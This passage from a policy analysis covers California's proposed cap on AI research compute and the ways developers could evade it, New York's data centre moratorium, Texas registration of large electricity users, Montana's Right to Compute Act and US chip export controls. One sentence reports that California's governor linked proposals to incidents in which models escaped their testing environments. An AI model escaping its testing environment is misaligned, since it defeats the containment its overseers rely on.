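| 50 per cent | 40 | 60 |
| 25 per cent | 13 | 180 |
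| 10 per cent | 4 | 540 |

Under a 50 per cent cap, a developer with growing sales might comply within months by serving more customers. It could also cut prices or offer free use to put the extra chips to use. Under a 10 per cent cap, it would need more than 13 times its present capacity for serving customers, which no company could build quickly.

The cap would therefore favour developers with many customers. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people could do far more research than a rival with better researchers and few users, and its allowance would grow with its sales. That is an odd result for a safety law, because the amount of research, and any danger in it, depends on the absolute amount of computing power used. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who uses the pseudonym Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 because he worries about fractional compute caps, although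 he supports other parts of the bill.

The best argument for setting the cap as a percentage is that it stays relevant as hardware improves, while a fixed limit in operations would soon be out of date. The Office could also lower the percentage if developers were getting around it by growing, and could use its other powers to limit progress directly.

A developer could also meet the cap by reclassifying work. In the example, it could relabel 10 of its 60 research units as risk mitigation, which would bring research down to 50 per cent without changing any experiments. The new label would sometimes be defensible, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

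Outsourcing would have a similar effect. Lifland and colleagues point out that a startup could do AI research with a large developer's model without a waiting period, and that the computing power would not count towards the developer's cap. If the developer moved 10 units of research to such a startup, its own research would fall to 50 units and the computing it used to serve customers would rise to 50. The startup's discoveries might then reach the developer.

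### How developers count operations

According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill measures computing power in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. They warn that a company could minimize its reported research share through its choice of counting method and the way it assigns its chips. Companies that own many kinds of chips would be better able to do this, which would also make the cap unfair.

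The choice of method can determine whether a company is breaking the law. A developer might have 100 of NVIDIA's current Rubin chips, with 60 used for research and 40 for customers. The research chips work with 16-bit numbers and are each rated at 4 × 10^15 operations per second, while the customer chips work with 8-bit numbers and are each rated at 17.5 × 10^15.

| Method of counting | Research share |
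|---|---|
| Hours of chip time | 60 per cent |
| Rated operations, in the number format each chip uses | 26 per cent |
| Operations performed, if research chips run at 40 per cent of rated speed and customer chips at 10 per cent | 58 per cent |

Under a 50 per cent cap, this developer could comply by choosing the second method, even though all three methods are applied to the same machines on the same day.

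The Office could prevent much of this by requiring every developer to use the same method, such as chip hours weighted by each chip's rated speed in one number format. Comparing chips suited to different kinds of work would still require some judgement, but a company could no longer choose its method after seeing the results.

### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues think the bill's most serious weakness is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer could avoid the waiting period, and perhaps the cap, by using a smaller model for its AI research. They argue that algorithms already improve so fast that a new model below the threshold could outperform the larger, older models that developers could use after waiting several months.

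Given published estimates of algorithmic progress, that is plausible only under favourable assumptions. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold of 10^25 operations. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers would need about 26 months to match Grok 4 within the threshold. Training the small model on a large model's outputs could shorten that time. Pistillo and Villalobos consider a tenfold saving possible, which would reduce the gap from 50 times to five and the wait to about 11 months.

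Eleven months is still longer than the "several-month" wait that Lifland and colleagues have in mind. But those rates come from years when humans did nearly all the research, and the bill exists because its supporters expect AI to speed up that work. The waiting period also might not prevent the shortcut, because Lifland and colleagues describe it as a ban on using a new model's output to improve *frontier* designs and training. A small model trained on that output might not be covered.

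They recommend removing or revising the exemption. This would not burden small companies, which the $1 billion test already excludes, but it would bring more of a large developer's ordinary work under the limits, including small models that have little to do with self-improvement. A narrower change would cover any model, whatever its size, that a developer uses to automate frontier research.

### Checking the figures and punishing violations

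Independent verification of the monthly reports would start 18 months after the cap. Until then, according to Lifland and colleagues, the Office would have no power to audit the companies. It could make up to six quarterly adjustments based on figures that nobody outside the companies had checked.

Employees might fill part of the gap by reporting figures they know are false. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks or legal violations, and requires large frontier developers to maintain an anonymous channel for internal reports, according to the National Law Review. Such reports are a poor substitute for an audit when the question is which of several defensible counting methods a company should have used, because employees would have no false figure to report.

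Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and the bill includes no criminal penalties. A court could order a company to comply and fine it for each day of each violation. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves this percentage blank as well. Lifland and colleagues worry that the penalties might be too weak.

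Whether they are right depends on the missing percentage. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would cost it less than 1 per cent of its revenue. If the legislature set the maximum at 1 per cent of annual revenue, the fine could reach $500 million a day, which no company of that size could afford for long.

### Reactions to the bill

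Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor SB 27. Their case rests partly on competition between developers. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the press conference, said companies know of basic safety practices but mostly do not follow them because none will risk falling behind. A law that slowed every leading developer at once would remove that excuse for the companies it covered, but it could not slow a developer with no business in California.

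Several employees of AI companies welcomed the bill. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI among its supporters, along with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called both SB 27 and AB 1 urgent and hoped Google would support them. These were personal views, and the companies may take different positions when the bill reaches a committee. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to define the "safe frontier" for AI development in law in 2027, according to Newsweek. He was calling for legislation in general, which a company can support without supporting this cap. Many companies would prefer a federal law, and a draft federal bill would bar states from regulating model development for three years.

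Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the bills favour established companies, a common criticism of AI regulation. He replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. That is true when they compete with smaller companies, but among the covered companies, the percentage cap would still favour those with the most customers.

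Supporters generally answer complaints about the details by saying that legislators can amend the bill and that time is short. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, and asked readers to suggest improvements to the bills and then support them. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation, but now thinks the risk is worth taking. This argument justifies some action soon, but the cap will not slow down a developer that can meet it by changing its counting method.

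### AB 1 and SB 11

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the same day. It would strengthen SB 53, lower that law's model threshold to 10^25 operations, and place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, which would let the state stop a training run without having licensed it.

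SB 11 would go further than either bill by imposing a moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the legislative package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which is probably a reference to SB 11. A moratorium would remove the need to calculate a research share, but the state would still have to define self-improving AI and find out which companies were building it.

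## Data centre permits and registration of large electricity users

States already influence where AI hardware can run through laws that don't mention chips. A large data centre usually needs a connection to the electricity grid and environmental approvals, for example for its backup generators. A state can stop a project by withholding either one, and it can require information before granting them. New York has paused environmental permits for new sites. Texas has made disclosure a condition of grid connection, and it keeps a register of large cryptocurrency mines.

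### New York's moratorium bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, A11560, on 4 June 2026. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives the votes as 102 to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate. The bill had not yet reached Governor Kathy Hochul on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

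The New York State Assembly's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) would bar the state's environment department for one year from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a large data centre. A data centre counts as large if its peak demand is 20 megawatts or more, and buildings on one site count together if they have the same owner or controller. The definition excludes research facilities controlled by a public research institution. The pause would not apply to renewals or changes of existing approvals, or to projects that start construction by the day the law takes effect.

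After the pause, a developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before approval. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the site's expected energy use, water use and public subsidies. The department would also study the industry and report the number, location, acreage and electrical load of the state's data centres. The report would show where New York's large computing sites are, but not what chips they hold or who rents them. It is due within 18 months, so the department could approve new sites for six months before finishing the study meant to guide its decisions.

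Other parts of the bill have no end date. Utilities would have to put large data centres in their own rate class, so that other customers do not pay for serving them. Every data centre with a peak load of 5 megawatts or more would need an independent verifier to confirm each year that it buys the required share of renewable electricity. That share would be a third from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 per cent from 2040.

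### Executive Order 62

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, which ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) calls the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centres. Phillips Lytle's *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026) says the order resulted from talks between the governor and the legislature after A11560 passed. Another law firm, Hodgson Russ, notes that she issued it instead of acting on the bill.

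The order requires the environment department to hold applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until the Department of Public Service completes a statewide environmental review. Linklaters says the pause lasts one year. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the pause covers only certain discretionary permits, and local governments can still issue theirs.

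The order and the bill would treat some projects in opposite ways. Suppose a developer had a complete application for a 60-megawatt site in early July but has not started building. The order lets the application proceed because it exempts those that officials had already found complete, but the bill would block it. A developer that had started building without completing its application could proceed under the bill but not under the order. If Hochul signs the bill while the order is in force, both projects would presumably have to wait.

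The order also excludes facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, along with Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides AI computing to researchers. A company could argue that a cluster for training frontier models is used mainly for research, though officials would probably reject that argument. The research exemption still shows that the order has little to do with AI risk, because an AI licence would most need to cover research clusters.

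Other states have considered similar measures, but New York is unusual in having acted on one. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April 2026, and legislators in at least a dozen more states had introduced proposals by June (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

### The Texas register of cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency mine is a data centre whose machines perform the calculations that add transactions to a currency's shared ledger. Mines mostly use specialised chips that cannot train AI models, but they need the same power and cooling as AI clusters. Several mining companies have converted sites to AI work.

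A 2023 Texas statute requires the largest mines to register with the state's utility regulator, which set out the details in November 2024. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*, an operator must register a mine if its total load exceeds 75 megawatts and the operator can choose to switch off at least 10 per cent of peak demand, for instance when prices rise. It has one working day to do so after the mine begins to receive power. It must report changes within 30 days and renew the registration by 1 March each year. The filing includes:

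- the company's legal name, corporate parents, principals and business names
- each mine's address, size and infrastructure, and the owner of the property
- the utilities that serve it
- its expected peak load for each of the next five years, and its actual peak and total consumption in the previous year
- the share of its load that the operator can switch off.

A company representative must swear that the filing is correct. The commission shares the information with the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid. The public has no access to the online system, and the commission has said it will release competitively sensitive details only if the law requires it to.

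An operator that fails to register faces a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation per day, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). MARA, a cryptocurrency mining company, asked for the lowest class of penalty, which is capped at $1,000 a day, but the commission doubted that this would deter such large companies. Even the $25,000 maximum is modest compared with the $90,000 a day that a mine drawing 75 megawatts spends on electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. The commission also confirmed that an unregistered mine may keep running, so the scheme is a register rather than a licensing system.

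An AI data centre does not have to register, because it does not add transactions to a cryptocurrency's ledger. Vistra, a power company, argued that the statute called for a register of large flexible electricity users in general. The commission replied that the statute clearly covers mines and does not mention other users. It also said that an operator who converts a mine to another use may let the registration lapse. A 200-megawatt mine could therefore leave the register when it converted to AI computing, which is when it would become relevant to AI policy. A site that kept some mining would stay on the register, but the commission declined to set up a process for working out how much of a site's load is mining.

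The Texas form is a good model for the hypothetical in-state register. It already records each site's location and operator, and peak load gives a rough idea of computing capacity. The legislature would mainly need to change which sites must file.

### Rules for other large electricity users

Texas collects information from AI data centres when they ask to join the grid. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, sets conditions for new users of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, disclose whether they have a similar request pending elsewhere in Texas, and give details of their backup generators. They must also install equipment that allows the utility to cut them off when the grid operator has to shed load. This gives Texas a physical means of shutting down whole sites, similar to the shutdown capability that California's SB 1047 sought for computing clusters, but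 the Texas law lets officials use it only to protect the grid.

In a June 2026 letter, Governor Greg Abbott credited SB 6 with meaningful steps but told regulators to make data centres pay all their electrical infrastructure costs (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). On 3 August he ordered the commission and ERCOT to verify every data centre project seeking a connection. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) reports that requests before ERCOT total over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and that about 90 per cent of the new requests come from data centres.

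Each project must disclose its public subsidies, electricity and water needs, on-site generation, cooling technology, measures to protect neighbours, and "ownership and controlling interests". ERCOT must refuse to connect any project that fails to comply. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* notes that the directive sets no timetable and does not specify how much detail a project must give about its corporate structure. Abbott's announcement said that no project could move forward until the audit was complete, but according to Pillsbury, the commission later let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit.

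At a legislative hearing on 19 August, regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over the "community impact" items and would rely on voluntary statements from developers (Holland & Knight, 2026). Those items include ownership, the information an AI regulator would most want.

Reporting duties have met resistance elsewhere too. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 93, which would have made data centres report their water use to their suppliers, because he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules before the state understood their effects. In early 2024 the federal Energy Information Administration ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A trade group and a mining company sued over the agency's use of an emergency procedure, and a judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The agency then withdrew it and agreed to destroy the data.

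### Megawatts as a substitute for an AI licence

At 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin chip and 40 per cent of rated speed, the three thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | Rubin chips at that size | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW (New York bill) | 8,000 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 50 MW (New York order) | 20,000 | 4 days | 36 days |
| 75 MW (Texas register and SB 6) | 30,000 | 2 days | 24 days |

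A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second, the threshold in the invented test laws, draws about 146 megawatts if it uses H100s and about 63 megawatts if it uses Rubin chips. Either cluster would exceed both New York thresholds. Only the H100 cluster would exceed the Texas threshold, even though the two have the same computing power. As chips become more efficient, larger training runs will fit under any fixed megawatt threshold.

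The 20-megawatt threshold covers nearly every site that matters for frontier training, but a determined developer could still get around it. A 19-megawatt site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 95 days. A developer could also train one model across several such sites in different towns, since the bill counts buildings together only when they share a site, although training across distant sites is harder. Existing data centres are a larger gap because the bill exempts renewals and modifications of existing approvals. An owner that replaced H100s with Rubin chips on the same power supply would get about 2.3 times the computing power.

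The threshold also covers many sites unrelated to frontier AI. New York's definition includes data processing, web hosting and support for streaming services, so a 20-megawatt site that stores films would wait as long as one that trains AI models.

Timing is a more basic problem. An environmental permit determines whether a building may go up and how much it may pollute, while the hypothetical in-state licence would require a decision before each frontier training run. Once a site has its permits, a new tenant can train any model there without further approval, and the environment department has neither the expertise nor the legal power to object.

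A moratorium can slow the growth of a state's computing power. According to DLA Piper, as of May 2026 developers had asked to connect data centres with nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to New York's grid. That is enough to power about 4.8 million Rubin chips. But developers can build in Pennsylvania or Texas instead, and models developed there can be sold in New York, so a moratorium would do little to slow AI development unless many states adopted one.

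Electricity thresholds are more useful for deciding whom to question. Utilities already meter every large site, so a state could find all those above 20 megawatts at almost no cost, then ask their owners what chips they have and whether they train models. Asking those questions would need a statute about computing, and a court would judge it as a regulation of computing rather than of electricity use.

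### Why the energy purpose matters

States have strong grounds for regulating electricity, water and pollution. A summary of A11560 from the New York State Assembly (2026) gives the industry's environmental, economic, infrastructure and public health effects as the reasons for the bill. Such a record helps in court. The Supreme Court has upheld a state moratorium on nuclear plants because its purpose was economic, whereas a safety purpose would have intruded on federal authority. The record may also help politically, since President Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws makes an exception for data centre infrastructure.

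The state keeps this advantage only if the law's details fit its stated purpose. A megawatt puts the same strain on the grid whether the computers are training a model or streaming a film, so a threshold that applies equally to both uses is easy to defend. A law that stopped a 20-megawatt training site but allowed a 100-megawatt streaming site would be hard to explain as an energy measure. If legislators praised a moratorium as a way to slow dangerous AI, challengers could also use those statements as evidence against it.

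Registering data centres for energy purposes also limits what officials may ask. The Texas commission justified its register as necessary to keep the grid reliable, and it rejected a Sierra Club proposal to collect more details partly because it did not need them for its own purposes. A utility regulator would have even weaker grounds for asking about training runs than Texas regulators have for requesting ownership records. The legislature could grant the authority to ask, but the new statute would then show that the state had a purpose other than energy.

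### The boundary with federal electricity regulation

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate retail sales to final users, local distribution and most matters concerning power plants. A data centre that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, which is why New York can consider a special rate class.

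States may not use their retail powers to set wholesale prices. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland programme that guaranteed a new power plant a different price from the one set in a federally supervised auction. A11560 comes close to this limit, because it would make large data centres pay for any increases in power prices and transmission fees that they cause. That is probably lawful, since the bill divides costs among retail customers and does not change wholesale rates.

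Authority over connections is less settled. States and utilities have traditionally decided how a large customer joins the grid. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider taking authority over how new users above 20 megawatts, the threshold in New York's bill, connect to interstate transmission lines. His proposal would leave retail sales to the states. In December 2025 FERC also ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, to write rules for data centres that connect beside power plants.

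A federal connection rule of the kind Wright proposed would threaten any state scheme that withholds a grid connection until the owner answers questions. It would affect New York's moratorium much less, because the moratorium works through environmental approvals that FERC does not issue. Texas is safest, because ERCOT's grid is largely separate from those of other states and falls outside most of FERC's authority over transmission and wholesale sales. If a state in PJM copied the Texas audit, federal rules could require its utilities to connect a project even if the owner had not disclosed who controls it.

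## State laws that protect a right to compute

Some state legislators want to make licences, moratoriums and other limits on computing harder to adopt. Montana enacted the first broad law to do this, the Right to Compute Act (SB 212), in April 2025. The act allows state and local governments in Montana to restrict private computing only if the restriction passes a test that courts usually reserve for limits on fundamental rights such as free speech.

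Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, sponsored SB 212, which covers computing of every kind. In 2023 he had sponsored a narrower law for cryptocurrency miners. It bars cities and counties from keeping mines out of industrial zones, according to Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025).

### What Montana's law covers

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines computational resources as any tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure that "facilitate any form of computation", or the storage, transmission or use of data. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms and networks. The definition has no size threshold, so a home computer and a cluster of 100,000 chips get the same protection.

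The Act binds the state, its counties and its cities. It applies to any law, ordinance, permit, condition, test or administrative practice that restricts the "common or intended use" of computational resources by their owner or the owner's "invitees". "Invitees" usually means people an owner allows onto a property, but it arguably includes customers who rent time on a cluster. If so, a rule that made an operator turn customers away would also have to pass the Act's test.

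A restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law, under which the government has the burden of proof. The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

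- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances that data centre buildings create, such as constant noise that makes neighbouring homes unpleasant to live in.

Governments may also cite other interests. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature limited governments to interests "in public health or safety", but legislators dropped those words.

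The Act protects computing only for "lawful purposes". A state could argue that once it bans unlicensed training, such training is no longer lawful and so is not protected. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would let the state exempt any restriction from the test.

A city has a better defence in the wording of the main clause. The clause covers restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The city could read this phrase as an extra condition, so that an owner would have to prove an infringement of one of those rights before the test applied. An owner would reply that the phrase describes every restriction on computing, and would cite the Act's findings, which apply the test to "any restrictions".

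### The duty for critical infrastructure

The Act places one duty on users of AI. Anyone who deploys a "critical" AI system that controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy. MultiState counts 22 categories of facility, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks.

The policy must consider a recognised standard, such as the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A plan the company prepared under federal requirements also counts.

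This duty is light. A system is critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define. Many routine tools are exempt, as are chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content. The company writes the policy after deploying the system and need not file it with anyone, and the Act sets no deadline or penalty. The original bill also required a way to disable the AI and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, but MultiState reports that legislators removed this requirement.

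### The model act and other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, publishes model bills for states to copy. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* has the same definition, test and four examples as Montana's law. It omits Montana's requirement to write a risk management policy, although it lists such policies as a compelling interest.

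Other states have gone in different directions:

- Arizona enacted HB 2342 in April 2025. According to MultiState, it only stops local governments from restricting a person's use of computing power at home.
- New Hampshire's House passed HB 1124 in March 2026 after a committee supported it by 15 votes to 0, as the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) records. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that the bill then went to interim study and did not become law.
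- Ohio's HB 392 left committee in amended form on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. No vote by the full House is known, and the bill will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it.
- Idaho's version failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.
- South Dakota's legislators also considered a version, Gizmodo reports, but in 2026 they passed a bill with nearly the opposite aim. The South Dakota Legislature's *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens* (2026) seeks to protect residents from higher utility costs and to clarify who may regulate data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

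The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* differs from Montana's law in ways that matter for a hardware licence. It protects the "development" as well as the use of computational resources, which include AI systems. But it restrains only local governments and state agencies, and its definition of a state agency excludes the legislature. The legislature could therefore still pass a licensing statute, although an agency that tried to enforce it might face a challenge under the Act.

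### A first dispute over the test

A lawsuit in Missoula, Montana, may show how strictly courts will apply the test. Weiss (2026) reports in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* that the city council changed its zoning rules in October 2026 to close what city staff called a "loophole" for data centres. The old rules allowed a data centre that took up less than half of a building. MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026) explains that the new rules define a data centre by its equipment instead of its floor area. CubCloud AI, a local company whose computers fill about 20 per cent of its premises, complied with the old rules but says the new ones prevent it from expanding.

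CubCloud sued on 4 November. Its lawyers at the Arizona-based Goldwater Institute argue that a blanket rule covering such a small operation cannot be narrowly tailored to problems like noise, light and pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The argument is strong if the city has no record of such problems at small sites, because it could have set a noise limit instead. The city attorney has said the city will defend the change.

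A council member is also preparing a two-year moratorium on data centres in heavy industrial zones, and the moratorium would be subject to the same test. The city could not extend it to cryptocurrency mines, because the 2023 law protects them in industrial zones.

### Would a register restrict use?

If Montana adopted the hypothetical in-state register, the owner of every large cluster would have to give the state the cluster's location, operator and capacity. Filing would not change what the owner could do with the machines, so the register probably would not restrict their use.

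Whether a state must justify a registration requirement under a right-to-compute law could depend on the penalty. If the law forbade owners to switch on an unregistered cluster, registration would be a condition of use, and an owner could demand that the state justify it. Texas's register of cryptocurrency mines avoids this problem because an unregistered mine may keep running while its operator faces fines. An owner could argue that a daily fine is effectively a charge for use, but any owner can avoid the fine by submitting a form.

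If a court applied the test anyway, the state would argue that it was protecting public safety. It could cite the Act's preamble, which records industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". It would also need to show that it could not get the information in a less restrictive way. The owner's best reply is that utilities already know which sites use a lot of power, but power use is an unreliable guide to computing capacity because newer chips do much more computing with the same electricity. A register that was limited to three facts and kept sensitive ones confidential would probably pass the test.

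New Hampshire's HB 1124 would have been harder for a register to satisfy because it would have applied the test to infringements of privacy as well as restrictions on use. An owner could therefore have challenged the disclosure requirement itself.

### Why a licence would probably fail

The in-state licence would clearly restrict use. It would bar the owner of a large AI cluster from training a frontier model without permission, and training is what the owner bought the cluster for.

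The state would say it wants to prevent catastrophic harm, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. That interest is not among the Act's four examples, but a court would very likely treat preventing mass deaths as an interest of the highest order. The state would have more trouble showing that it needs to license *training*. Most people cannot use a model until its developer releases it, so a court would ask why the state did not require safety tests before release instead.

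Montana could answer that some dangers arise earlier. California's governor, for example, has linked his state's proposals to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. But those incidents most directly support rules about secure testing, which would restrict developers less than a general power to refuse permission to train models.

The licence is also poorly suited to its purpose. It would cover a harmless model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations but miss a dangerous one trained with slightly fewer. A developer who was refused a licence could train the same model in Idaho and sell it in Montana, so the state would struggle to show that the licence protects anyone.

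Montana could improve its chances by requiring permission only after tests found a specific dangerous capability. It would also need clear grounds for refusal and a deadline of a few days, since a large modern cluster can finish a frontier training run in about a week. Even then, the state would have to prove that a duty to fix and report the problem would not be enough.

### Repeal, other states and federal law

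Montana's Right to Compute Act gives less protection against a licensing requirement that the legislature itself passes. One legislature cannot bind the next by ordinary statute, so Montana could repeal the Act or pass a licensing law that applies despite it. If the new law did not mention the Act, courts would try to give effect to both, but would usually follow the later and more specific law if the two conflicted. Cities, counties and state agencies cannot override a statute. A Montana governor who tried to pause data centre permits by executive order, as New York's did, would have to satisfy the Act's test.

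The legislature also found that the Montana constitution's protections for property and expression already "embody the notion of" a right to use computational resources. If the state's courts agreed, repealing the statute would not remove the right. The courts may find this view persuasive, but they interpret the constitution themselves and are not bound by the legislature's finding.

The Act does not bind other states. If California required a licence for every model sold there, a developer with a cluster in Montana would need one to sell its models in California, even though Montana law protects the cluster. The Act also does not bind private companies, so an investor-owned utility can decline to supply a site without passing the test.

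Federal law prevails over Montana's Right to Compute Act wherever the two conflict. A Montana company must obey federal export controls on chips, and Congress could require a license to train AI models in the state without showing a compelling interest under state law. No state statute can preempt federal law, and a clause in the Act confirms that it does not.

A state constitutional amendment protecting a right to compute would be harder to repeal than a statute. It would bind the legislature as well as cities and agencies, and removing it would take another amendment. In Montana, two-thirds of all legislators (100 of 150) must propose an amendment before it goes to the voters. A state amendment would not bind Congress or other states.

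New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment providing that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Cornerstone's *CACR6* records that a committee opposed it 17 to 0 and that the House rejected it in January 2026. Two months later the House passed HB 1124, which lists interests that can justify restrictions. Because HB 1124 is a statute, a later legislature could change it.

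### The arguments over these laws

Supporters regard a computer as a tool for expression and as property that its owner should be free to use unless the government can prove a need to interfere. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argues in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) that the rights to speak, innovate and own property now depend on the right to use technology. That argument works well against a ban on encryption software or home computers, but less well against a licence for a billion-dollar cluster, whose owner has many other ways to speak.

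Supporters argue that predictable rules attract business. In testimony for HB 1124, ALEC warned that legal complexity burdens small and medium-sized companies most and said the bill would draw responsible entrepreneurs to New Hampshire. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* counts more than 100 AI laws that states enacted in 2025.

Montana's experience so far does not settle the claim about investment. Quantica proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Broadview after the Act became law, but it may have chosen the site for other reasons. According to Tranel's *Who Pays, Who Bears the Risk?* (2026), another developer withdrew plans for a 600-megawatt site near Great Falls because it could not get power quickly enough. Tranel argues that serious developers value clear local rules, which protect investors as well as residents.

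Critics object most to the loss of local control. After Quantica announced its plans in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of the county's voters for any data centre. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the chair of the county commission as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do." News From The States reports that, in addition to the Act, a recent Montana Supreme Court decision on wind farms may also bar the proposed ordinance, because the decision limits counties' power to zone by citizens' initiative. The commissioners voted to seek a court ruling.

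Gizmodo reports a related criticism, that laws framed as protecting individual freedom may mainly benefit large corporations. The laws' lack of a size threshold supports this view, since many governments are trying to restrict data centres but few have tried to restrict home computers.

The other main worry is the cost of electricity. Tranel calculates that a 600-megawatt site would use nearly 85 per cent as much power as the local utility, NorthWestern Energy, supplies on average in Montana. Mountain Journal reports that the Broadview site would use more than the rest of the state combined. Quantica says that it, rather than other customers, would pay for the additional power.

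Higher electricity bills are not among the Act's four examples of a compelling interest, and they probably do not count as a common-law nuisance. A city that banned a data centre to keep bills down would therefore struggle to defend the ban. A separate electricity rate for data centres would be easier to defend, because it makes them pay their own costs without limiting how they use their machines.

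## Federal controls on AI chips and computing power

Federal law controls which AI chips may go abroad and, since November 2026, who may use large numbers of them in foreign data centres. It mostly does not regulate chips that companies own and use inside the United States. No known federal rule requires an American company to get a licence for a computing cluster, register it, or report what it trains there. The Biden administration tried to create a reporting duty through a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department finished writing the rules.

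### The Export Control Reform Act

The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the President to control three kinds of transaction:

- an export, which sends an item out of the United States
- a re-export, which sends it from one foreign country to another
- an in-country transfer, which changes who uses the item, or for what, within one foreign country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and decides licence applications. Suppose an American company ships servers to a cloud company in Malaysia, which later sells half of them to a firm in Vietnam and the rest to a Malaysian competitor. The original shipment is an export, the sale to Vietnam is a re-export, and the sale to the competitor is an in-country transfer. Each may need its own licence, even though no American takes part in the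 later sales.

Most AI chips come from Taiwan and may never pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still controls them if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every maker of advanced chips does.

A wilful violation of the Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, so an unlicensed shipment worth $30 million could cost the seller $60 million. The Act also exempts BIS from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so the agency can put a rule into force before taking comments.

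### Which chips and customers need a licence

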